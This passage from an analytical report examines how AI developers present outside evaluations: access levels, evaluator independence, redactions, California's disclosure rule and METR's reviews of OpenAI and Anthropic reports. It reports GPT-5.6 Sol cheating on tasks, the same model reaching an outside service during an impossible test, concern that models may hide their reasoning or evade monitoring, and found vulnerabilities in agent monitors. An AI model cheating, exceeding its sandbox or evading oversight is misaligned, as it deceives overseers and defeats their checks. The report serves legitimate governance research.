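| Choice and payment | Partnership with OpenAI; METR accepts no compensation, but companies provide access and tokens | Not stated |
| Question | How long a software task the model can complete, and whether it could fully automate AI research | The same |
| Version | The final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual restrictions | "GPT-5.6 Sol" |
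| Model's reasoning | METR could read it in raw form | Not stated |
| Other information | Test scores, internal incidents, answers to a questionnaire and a guide to OpenAI's coding software | Other test results and incident reports |
| Time and computing power | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timing | Before release | Not stated |
| Time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, none of them robust | Not a robust measurement; no figures |
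| Conclusion | No fully automated AI research; below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | No fully automated AI research |
| Publication | Under a confidentiality agreement, with OpenAI's approval required | Not stated |

OpenAI's summary is accurate but incomplete. The company labeled it as its own summary, reported the cheating and disclosed that METR had relied on information from OpenAI. There is a case for leaving out three figures that METR itself didn't trust, since many journalists would have quoted only one. But readers of the summary would not know about the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is the clearest sign of how badly the measurement failed.

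OpenAI also put its own explanation for the cheating in the middle of the summary, suggesting that the behavior might come from better instruction following and from training the model to persist. The words "we believe" mark this as OpenAI's view, but a hurried reader could still attribute it to METR. METR noted instead that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. A developer should give its response to an evaluator's findings in a separate paragraph.

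The omissions do not all favor OpenAI. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's bad behavior and shared the incidents, but OpenAI left this out too. It also omitted METR's warning that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, which METR gave because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

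A few more sentences would have closed most of the gaps:

METR had access to the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, and could read the model's raw reasoning. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. It needed our approval to publish.

METR could have improved its own account too, by stating how long it had the model and how much computing power it used.

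### Schemes for grading involvement

Several groups have proposed standard terms for describing outside involvement. These schemes grade different things, so an evaluation can rank high on one and low on another.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments by purpose. *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning. *Robustness* assessments use different methods from the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards. *Supplementation* adds expertise or labor that the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so a company should not present it as a check. The Forum also allows people inside the company to do some robustness assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. A summary that uses the term "robustness" should therefore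 state whether the assessors were outsiders.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. How much access is enough depends on the evaluation. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests may require only the public version, while testing whether it hides its intentions requires access to at least its reasoning.

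*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard Level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to reach Level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

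Charnock and colleagues grade access to the model and to information about it. With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With *white-box* access, evaluators can examine the internals fully and train the model further. The scheme grades the time evaluators get separately, from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

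None of these schemes prescribes wording for a public summary. The claims in the last column below are what the definitions seem to support.

| Scheme and level | What the outsider did or had | What a summary could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Forum: confirmation | Repeated or reviewed the developer's work | An outsider checked our assessment and reached this conclusion about it |
| Forum: robustness | Used different methods or attacked the safeguards | Someone tested our conclusion in another way, with this result |
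| Forum: supplementation | Contributed expertise or labor | Outside experts helped us, but did not check our conclusion |
| AEF-1 | Worked under minimum conditions | The evaluation met a basic standard, whatever it found |
| Assurance Level 1 | Relied heavily on information from the company | An auditor assessed this system and took much of our information on trust |
| Assurance Level 2 | Saw more internal evidence and assessed the company as a whole | An auditor checked our claims about company-wide risks against internal evidence |
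| Assurance Level 3 | Would take still less on trust, across systems and processes | Nothing yet |
| Assurance Level 4 | Could rule out significant deception | Nothing yet |
| Access Level 1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Evaluators looked for problems that are visible from outside the model |
| Access Level 2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Evaluators also used some internals to search for hidden abilities |
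| Access Level 3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Evaluators had the access least likely to miss a dangerous ability |

Readers can misunderstand even shared terms. OpenAI wrote that AISI had "extensive grey box access" when it attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, meaning that AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' labels. These all concern the safeguards around the model, whereas Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to the inside of the model. A summary should therefore list what the evaluator could see, even if it also gives a level of access.

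Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice. The lowest level corresponds to "best practice", and the next two to "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. A company could therefore claim "best practice" access when it gave its evaluators only the lowest level in the scheme.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit neatly into one access level. Its access to the model was black-box by these definitions, although it could read the model's reasoning and had a version without restrictions. The incident reports and questionnaire answers it received went beyond minimal information. A single level would hide these differences, so a developer would do better to report model access, information and time separately.

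The people who design these schemes also have interests in them. The Frontier Model Forum speaks for developers, and its report recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if companies accepted the proposal. A developers' association can be expected to ask for less scrutiny than evaluators do, though neither group's interests make the definitions wrong.

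### Independence

The obvious threat to an evaluator's independence is payment by the company it assesses. METR avoids this by refusing compensation, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. An organization with that much money can risk offending a developer, which a small firm that depends on a few contracts may be unable to do.

Even an evaluator that refuses payment depends on developers for access. METR needs developers to provide models before release and the tokens to run them, and no US law obliges a company to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Evaluators can feel this pressure even if a developer makes no threats, because they know a harsh report might end their access.

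Long relationships between developers and evaluators make this harder to judge. OpenAI has worked with its red-teaming organizations over many releases, and argues that they learn more about its safeguards each time. This is an advantage, since a newcomer with a few weeks might spend most of them learning how the system works. But an organization that has found problems in every release for years also doesn't want to lose the developer as a customer. A developer could keep its experienced testers and add one new organization for each release.

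People also move between developers and evaluators, which can create conflicts of interest even without any payment. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, and one who has just left may be assessing tests they designed. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. They would also require disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators, many of whom learned the work at a developer. It might be enough at first to disclose recent employment and keep people from evaluating their own former projects.

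### Evaluators inside the company

METR thinks that tests before release cannot answer one of the most important questions about new models: whether a model that seems better behaved is safer or has learned to evade the company's monitoring. OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior because it was fairly open. If a later model seemed to behave better, METR argues, outsiders couldn't tell why without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

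In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI named its first four assessors in November.

METR has published some results of its work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities. In November, METR published a heavily redacted study of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems.

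It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the September commitments. By March, six months earlier, a METR employee had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. The commitments could still matter if they replace occasional visits with a permanent arrangement. OpenAI's November announcement named the evaluators, but the public will need their findings to judge whether the access was useful.

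The term "embedded" could become as vague as "outside experts". An evaluator who works on site but has no access to incident records might learn less than a remote one with full logs. A company that mentions embedded evaluators in a summary should state how many there were, how long they stayed, which systems they could examine, and what they asked for but did not get. METR has proposed three subjects for embedded evaluators to study: what they can learn about misalignment from internal incidents, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

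### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about security. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its classifiers may learn how to defeat the safeguards, and so could a thief who broke into the evaluator's computers. Charnock and colleagues add that even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because someone can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it produces. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

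These worries are reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Models under test can also cause security problems. When AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems.

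Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to have only the information they need, and suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That makes sense if the developer knows how far away the model is, but the estimate usually comes from the developer's own tests, and an outside evaluator might find errors in them.

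Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries. Evaluators could read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, use accounts that expire automatically, or examine a model's internals through an interface, without receiving the model itself. A single contact person could reduce the burden on the developer's staff. But some technical tools are not ready, and those that hide sensitive data during testing still need to become more efficient.

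Security is a good reason to limit evaluators' access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the details of its classifiers. It is a much weaker reason to give an evaluator five days instead of twenty, because fifteen more days with the same interface add little risk of a leak. Developers usually set short deadlines to protect the release schedule, and they should give that as the reason.

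A developer that limits access can still describe honestly what its evaluators did. Larkspur, for example, could publish this:

> We chose two outside organizations, Pellworth and Harrow Lab, to attack our biology filters from January 4 to 29. We paid Harrow Lab $60,000. Pellworth took no fee but used $20,000 of free credits. Both tested the release version with all safeguards on and could see which filter blocked each request. Neither could read the model's reasoning, because we had no secure way to share it. They got past the filters in 3 of 1,200 attempts. Both reported on January 29, the day before our chief executive approved the preview. Nobody outside the company tested the model for cyberattacks or loss of control. Both organizations may publish their findings after we check them for confidential information.

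This account is less flattering than the phrase "leading outside experts". It shows that Larkspur had one day to consider the results before its chief executive approved the preview, and that no outsider examined cybersecurity, where the model came closest to a threshold that the company said the model had not reached.

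## Deciding what to withhold, and marking what was withheld

Larkspur did not publish the three requests that got past its biology filters, and few readers would want it to. But a company can use the same discretion to leave out details that are merely embarrassing.

According to the UK AISI, what evaluators should share was still an open question after discussions between AI companies and an international network of government institutes. One member of that network, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published advice in July 2026 on the website of the government department ISED. The institute recommends transparency by default, except for dangerous datasets, findings that would help someone misuse a model, and test questions that could leak into training data. Companies and evaluators also cite trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and national security as reasons for withholding information.

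### When each reason applies

Some information is dangerous whoever publishes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: detailed information on acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, on completing a critical step of an attack, and on particular pathogens when that information is not widely known. In cybersecurity, a working attack on an unfixed software flaw would be comparable. A test's questions, its answer key and the model's responses can all contain such information, so a developer has good reason to withhold them.

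Facts about a test are rarely dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed STREAM criteria that the experts they consulted flagged as sensitive, but they kept the criteria for reporting the number of questions and the graders' qualifications. A developer that cites biosecurity as its reason for omitting these details should explain why it disagrees with those experts.

*Test questions* need protection for a different reason. If a later model trains on them, its score will rise even if its ability doesn't. ISED warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test, though how large is still disputed. Some publishers add a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that helps people detect whether a document has entered a training set. METR prints one at the end of its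 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

This reason applies to the questions and answers, and it weakens once strong models all score near the maximum and the test has little left to measure. It is also weaker when the developer wrote the test and no outsider has seen it. Secrecy then keeps the questions away from other companies' models, but the developer still has the questions and its own training data. ISED suggests that impartial third parties are well suited to keeping private test sets.

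*Details of safeguards* can help someone defeat them. These details include a prompt that gets past a filter, the exact instructions given to a monitoring system, and the topics on which a classifier often fails. ISED compares publishing safeguard tests in full to handing out a step-by-step playbook. The success rate, the number of attempts and the hours a team needed don't show an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. Withholding these figures too mostly protects the developer's reputation, because attackers will keep trying whether or not they know the rate.

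*Trade secrets* are, roughly, facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that the owner tries to protect. A company's method of filtering training data could qualify. Companies can easily overuse trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information, because almost anything about a new model interests rivals and the company benefits from withholding it. A useful check is whether a competitor could use the information to build or improve something. A bad test result might hurt sales, but a rival couldn't do much with it beyond mentioning it in advertising.

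An evaluator's confidentiality duties can be extensive. In February 2026, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which company made it. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff about room-booking displays that show meeting names, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Outside official communications, staff should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no lab has anything close to a certain ability.

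These precautions make it easier for companies to trust METR with unreleased models, but they also mean that some of the people who know most about those models can say little about them. METR sorts the company data it holds into four categories by how much a leak would hurt the company, so the categories don't show how much the public needs the information. The most sensitive category includes model architectures, release dates and internal incidents. The public has little need to know an architecture, but incidents are some of the best evidence about whether a company controls its models.

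Confidentiality goes too far when it covers an evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI had the right to block parts of METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some of its conclusions, but the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the account only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR changed no conclusions because of this check, and it remained free to publish anything that depended only on public information. Evaluators owe the duty of confidentiality to the developer, which can waive it, so when a developer writes "our evaluator's findings are confidential," it has usually chosen to keep them confidential.

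*National security* covers classified knowledge about weapons and the methods of government testers. Even friendly governments have reason to limit what they share with one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. National security is the easiest reason for a company to abuse because so few people can question it. When a government body asks for a cut, the company should name that body if it is allowed to. A request from an agency with classified knowledge deserves more weight than a company's own guess about what might interest a foreign government.

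### What readers lose

The most obvious loss is replication, because outsiders cannot repeat a test if the developer withholds its prompts or scoring rules. But even full disclosure would not always make replication possible. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a very detailed report may still describe a private version of a model, private software or a private test. Withholding does the most harm when one missing setting is all that prevents an outsider from repeating the work.

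Withholding information also makes *outside correction* harder, as two examples from Anthropic show. The first comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff members believed Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic disclosed in its system card that three of them had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Any careful reader could have raised the same objection, because Anthropic had published the original answers.

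In the second example, the mistake was in private material. While METR was reviewing a 2025 report, Anthropic told it that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The public could not have caught this error, and Anthropic might not have caught it if METR hadn't asked.

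Developers' reports are harder to compare when each withholds something different. If one company publishes its model's score without the experts' score, and another does the reverse, a reader learns little from comparing the two reports. It would be better if all developers left out the same items.

*Public trust* is harder to measure. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to serious heart risks. Cases like this give people reason to suspect the worst whenever a company withholds information, so even a company with honest reasons benefits from showing that it isn't hiding a bad result.

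### Between publishing and hiding

A developer that cannot publish a detail can often publish a general description of it. For a dangerous dataset, ISED recommends explaining how the evaluators created and validated it, and giving enough information about its contents for readers to judge the results. For example, a developer could describe a dataset as "forty questions on laboratory work, written by virologists and checked by a second group" without revealing any of the questions.

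An *altered example* shows how hard a test is. McCaslin and colleagues print an invented question and answer with the dangerous parts blacked out. The reader can still see the kind of task, the length of some of the missing passages, and that the question is about as hard as the test's average. ISED suggests synthetic examples, which evaluators write specially for publication. A synthetic question can be easier to read than a redacted one, but someone should confirm that it is as difficult as the real ones.

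The next option is to give the material to *governments or vetted reviewers only*. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets what it needs to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more under suitable controls, and developers get the detailed findings they need to fix problems. A jailbreak method would therefore go to the developer and perhaps a government institute, while the public would get a high-level description of the test.

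Each additional recipient is another place from which someone can steal the material. An attacker stole METR's key for public AI models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). Around the time attackers were probing METR's systems in May, one of those systems had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had accidentally put in a database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR has no indication that the attackers discovered it.

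METR had invested in security before either incident, and a smaller evaluator may be easier to steal from. The incidents are a reason to limit copies and have reviewers read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but they don't justify withholding it from every outside reviewer. Thieves also target developers, and nobody else can check a detail that only the developer has seen.

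*Delayed publication* works for information that is sensitive only for a time. A developer can describe a flaw in its filters after fixing it, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered contractors' chats. Anthropic also published some information about training pressure on its models' reasoning in a later system card, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Delay doesn't help with instructions for making a pathogen, which stay dangerous. A company that postpones publication should give a date or a condition, such as "when we have fixed the flaw", so that readers can tell the delay from a refusal.

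Finally, STREAM proposes *attestation*. The developer leaves a sensitive detail out of its public report, gives it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement about it in the report. To avoid losing points under STREAM, the developer must explicitly confirm that it shared this specific information. A general remark that "we shared our results with the government" is not enough. McCaslin and colleagues allow attestation for any information a developer reasonably believes it should not publish, including evidence of how thoroughly it tried to bring out a model's abilities.

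An attestation's value depends on its wording. "We have reviewed the evaluation" commits the reviewer to almost nothing. In a useful statement, the reviewer would name the material they saw, say whether it supports the published claim, and list anything they asked for but didn't get. Even then, readers get another verdict without the evidence, which is what Cotra objects to. Attestations are therefore best kept for details that the developer cannot safely describe or alter.

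### Sorting a biological assessment

Suppose Larkspur also gave its model a written test of 150 laboratory questions and now has to decide which parts of its biological assessment to publish. In the table, "public" items go in the system card, "restricted" items go to a government institute and vetted reviewers under security controls, and "secret" items stay with the few Larkspur employees who need them.

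| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and answer format | Public | Readers need them to interpret the score, and they don't help an attacker |
| Score: 62%, with a margin of error of 8 points | Public | This is the main result, and an attacker with access could judge the model's ability by using it |
| Human baseline: 12 virologists, who averaged 55% in eight hours | Public | Readers can't interpret the score without a comparison |
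| Names of the virologists | Secret | Their number and qualifications are enough, and publicity could expose them to pressure |
| Text of the questions and the answer key | Restricted | Some are dangerous and all could leak into training data, but reviewers must judge whether the test measures the right skill |
| One altered sample question | Public | It shows how difficult the test is without the dangerous details |
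| Scores for each of ten topics | Restricted | They would show an attacker where the model helps most |
| The model's full answers | Restricted, read on Larkspur's premises | Some may amount to instructions, but reviewers need them to check the grading |
| Kinds of filter, and the products they cover | Public | Customers need this to choose and connect a product safely |
| The filter's exact rules and cut-off scores | Restricted | They would help someone write requests that pass |
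| The three requests that got past the filters | Restricted | Larkspur can publish a general description once it has fixed the flaws |
| The filter's weights and passwords | Secret | Reviewers can test the filter without having a copy |

The scores by topic are the most debatable entry. Biosecurity researchers could use them to decide which defenses to strengthen first, and the topics might be so broad that an attacker would learn little. Larkspur could publish separate scores for planning and for laboratory work, and restrict access to the finer breakdown.

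The company should also check what readers could work out by combining the public items. ISED advises evaluators to analyze what someone could infer from the information they share, and METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. For Larkspur, readers could recover a withheld topic score by subtraction. A score of 62% on 150 questions means 93 correct answers. If the ten topics have 15 questions each, and the company withholds only the sensitive topic's score while publishing nine others that add up to 80 correct answers, anyone can calculate that the model got 13 of the 15 sensitive questions right.

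As far as possible, Larkspur should decide which items to withhold before it knows the results. If it planned to publish the score but decided the score was sensitive after the model did worryingly well, reviewers should ask why.

### California's rule on redactions

The California Legislature allows a frontier developer to redact the documents it publishes under section 22757.12 when the cut is "necessary to protect" one of four things:

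- the developer's trade secrets;
- the developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

A developer may also redact information when necessary to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

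The list of permitted grounds does not include embarrassment, commercial sensitivity that falls short of a trade secret, or a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator. A developer with such an agreement would still need to show that the information fits one of the permitted grounds. The list also omits the risk of test questions leaking into training data, although a developer might argue that its private test questions are trade secrets.

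The *character* of a redaction is presumably the kind of information the developer removed, and the *justification* is the reason. The law does not specify how precise either must be. A company could put one sentence at the front of a long document saying that it had removed technical details to protect trade secrets and public safety. Readers would then know that cuts existed but not where they were or which conclusions they affected. A mark at each cut is much more useful. Larkspur could write:

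> [We removed about 60 words on how the biology filter scores a request. Ground: cybersecurity. The details would help someone write requests that score just below the cut-off. Pellworth has read the passage and found that it supports our description of the filter.]

This tells readers the subject and length of the withheld passage, the legal ground for withholding it, and the particular harm that publishing it could cause. It also names an outsider who has read the passage and gives the outsider's conclusion.

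The duty to keep the original lets the Attorney General compare it with the published text in a later dispute. This section gives the public no right to see the original, whereas Illinois will at least let its outside auditors read such originals.

The bigger weakness is that the rule applies to redactions, while the law requires only summaries. Larkspur must mark and explain the cut if it drafts a passage about its filter and then blacks it out, but if it never writes the passage, it has arguably redacted nothing. A short, vague summary may therefore need no redactions, though the ban on misleading statements still applies. A careful company could also list the subjects it left out, even though the law doesn't clearly require this.

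### How METR checked Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has let an outsider compare redacted reports with the originals. It first did this before California's rule took effect, with a pilot report published in October 2025 on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR both the original and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

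METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

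The cuts were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed text fit these reasons, and that the details could plausibly help competitors. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been removed.

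METR found that two of the redactions mattered to its assessment. One removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, but recommended that it summarize them. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared the estimate with METR and gave some details of how the two models differed.

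METR used this information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, but it could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that included numbers METR had to take on trust from Anthropic. METR tried to reduce this dependence by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's, which is reassuring but far from a full check.

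METR applied the same four criteria to the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. Anthropic had made five redactions and explained each in a footnote, labeling four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety". METR agreed with most of the labels, but it considered one of the four intellectual property redactions commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It would have labeled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would harm Anthropic to some extent without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that some information from one passage could have been published with little harm.

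METR treated the label on the fourth passage as a small matter, but it could be more serious under California's rule, because "trade secrets" is a permitted ground for withholding information and "commercially sensitive" is not. If companies describe everything a rival might like to know as intellectual property, the list of permitted grounds will barely limit what they withhold.

The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6, but some of what Anthropic told it privately changed its view of particular points. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and several answers led it to drop or soften an objection. For example, it had criticized how Anthropic scanned training environments for incentives to seek power, and became less concerned after Anthropic shared further results. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people at Anthropic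 had done a basic check of those. METR published these two facts, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in its own report. Readers could not have learned about this larger body of withheld evidence from the five marked redactions alone.

### What was cut from the GPT-5 report

Evaluators' own reports can also have redactions. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organization had cut from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had removed details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

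His list is short and clear, and METR could have printed it in the report. But his assurance means only that METR would have reached the same conclusions in an uncut version, not that the missing material was unimportant. The checklist was for OpenAI to confirm facts that METR could not observe, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. Readers of the GPT-5 report therefore could not examine some of the evidence behind that confidence.

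METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the front that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### The limits of a redaction check

A reviewer who sees both the full and published versions of a document can confirm that every cut is marked, that the labels describe the cuts fairly, and that the missing passages don't contradict the published argument. These findings rule out the crudest kind of deception, in which a company blacks out a bad result and calls it a trade secret.

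The reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether the original is true. If Anthropic's estimate of effective compute was wrong, it was wrong in both versions. Comparing the two versions also won't reveal a test that the company ran but never wrote about. To find such tests, a reviewer would need internal company records, interviews or a whistleblower. In October 2025, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in relation to sabotage risk, and METR had to take its word for this.

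The check also applies only to the version the reviewer saw. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, from February 11 and March 3, because Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. METR (2026) recommends its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. METR expected the public version to resemble the March one in content, though not necessarily in wording. An attestation should therefore give the date of the document it covers, and the reviewer should confirm that the published text matches that document.

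Finally, readers need to know whether the reviewer could have published an unfavorable opinion. Anthropic made no changes to METR's October review. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and disclosed the change. But Anthropic also had a general right to veto the March review, which METR hopes to replace with a right to remove only sensitive information. When a company has such a veto, a published approval is weaker evidence, because the company could have blocked an unfavorable review.

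## Publishing the evaluators' own findings and their disagreements

Readers of an evaluator's findings need to know who controlled the final text. Developers and evaluators have settled this in four main ways.

The developer can summarize the evaluators' findings itself, as OpenAI did with METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind has done even more of the work itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), DeepMind's outside testers gave the company their analyses and raw data, and company staff then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. A reader of such an account can infer that the testing happened and that the company was willing to publish this version of the results, which the testers might have described quite differently.

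An evaluator and a developer can also agree on a paragraph, as METR and Anthropic did for the Claude Opus 5.5 card. The evaluator then accepts every sentence in it, but may have wanted others that the developer refused.

A third possibility is a separate report that the developer may veto. In November 2025, METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because, METR explained, OpenAI had shared sensitive information. On the same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that independent assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Lawyers can check a report for confidential information, but giving a communications team the right of approval makes the report less independent, because that team looks after the company's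 image.

Finally, the evaluator can publish a separate report, on which the developer may only point out errors or ask that particular secrets be removed. The conclusions are then the evaluator's own, although the evaluator may have softened them to stay on good terms with the company.

If developers can veto publication, the public record can be distorted even if no report is altered. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten models and finds serious problems in three. If the developers block those three reports, the public sees only the seven favorable ones. A favorable report is therefore weaker evidence when the developer had a veto, while an unfavorable one is, if anything, stronger, because the developer chose not to block it.

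Readers can infer very little if no report appears. Perhaps nobody tested the model, the evaluator hasn't finished, the evaluator found nothing worth reporting, or the developer vetoed the report. Silence is more informative if the evaluator announced its work in advance, because people will then ask what happened to the report. A developer that allows such an announcement weakens its own veto.

### METR's review of May 2026

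Anthropic gave METR that permission in early 2026 for a review of one section of its February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. On May 8, METR published its finding that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. It reasoned first that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate AI research. It then reasoned that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields, so the model could not automate those either. Because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, the first claim rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff members that METR had already criticized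 in March.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises objections to each step. The lowest likelihood staff could choose in the survey was that the model was "unlikely" to become a drop-in replacement within three months, which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at zero. The survey also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people toward reassuring answers. METR thought AI research would probably serve as an early warning for other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue the point and, ideally, give evidence.

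The most important gap, in the last step, was that Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research without it. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then become fast enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about, even though the model stayed below the level Anthropic had tested for.

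METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any relevant field during its months on sale. Much of this evidence appeared only after the release. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion in February was correct, but the evidence it published did not justify that conclusion.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The original assesses the risk report as it stood on April 27, and the updated version takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. The two differ on two points:

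- Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in the original review and dropped it from the updated one, because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer.
- The survey asked about the model with "modest" improvements to the software around it, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its report, which slightly overstated the result. METR dropped this minor issue too, because it expected Anthropic to add the word.

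Both expected changes correct Anthropic's description of the survey. Neither addresses the survey's design or the possibility of rapid progress before full automation. METR kept those objections in the updated review and promised to publish another version if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinions.

METR recommends the original, with good reason. According to the updated version's summary, METR had no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it was judging a text that Anthropic had not yet published. A reader who skipped the appendix might never learn about the missing answer.

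Anthropic deserves some credit because it could have redacted sensitive information from the review or vetoed it, and did neither. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, and a finding of high risk would have been a harder test of the company's restraint.

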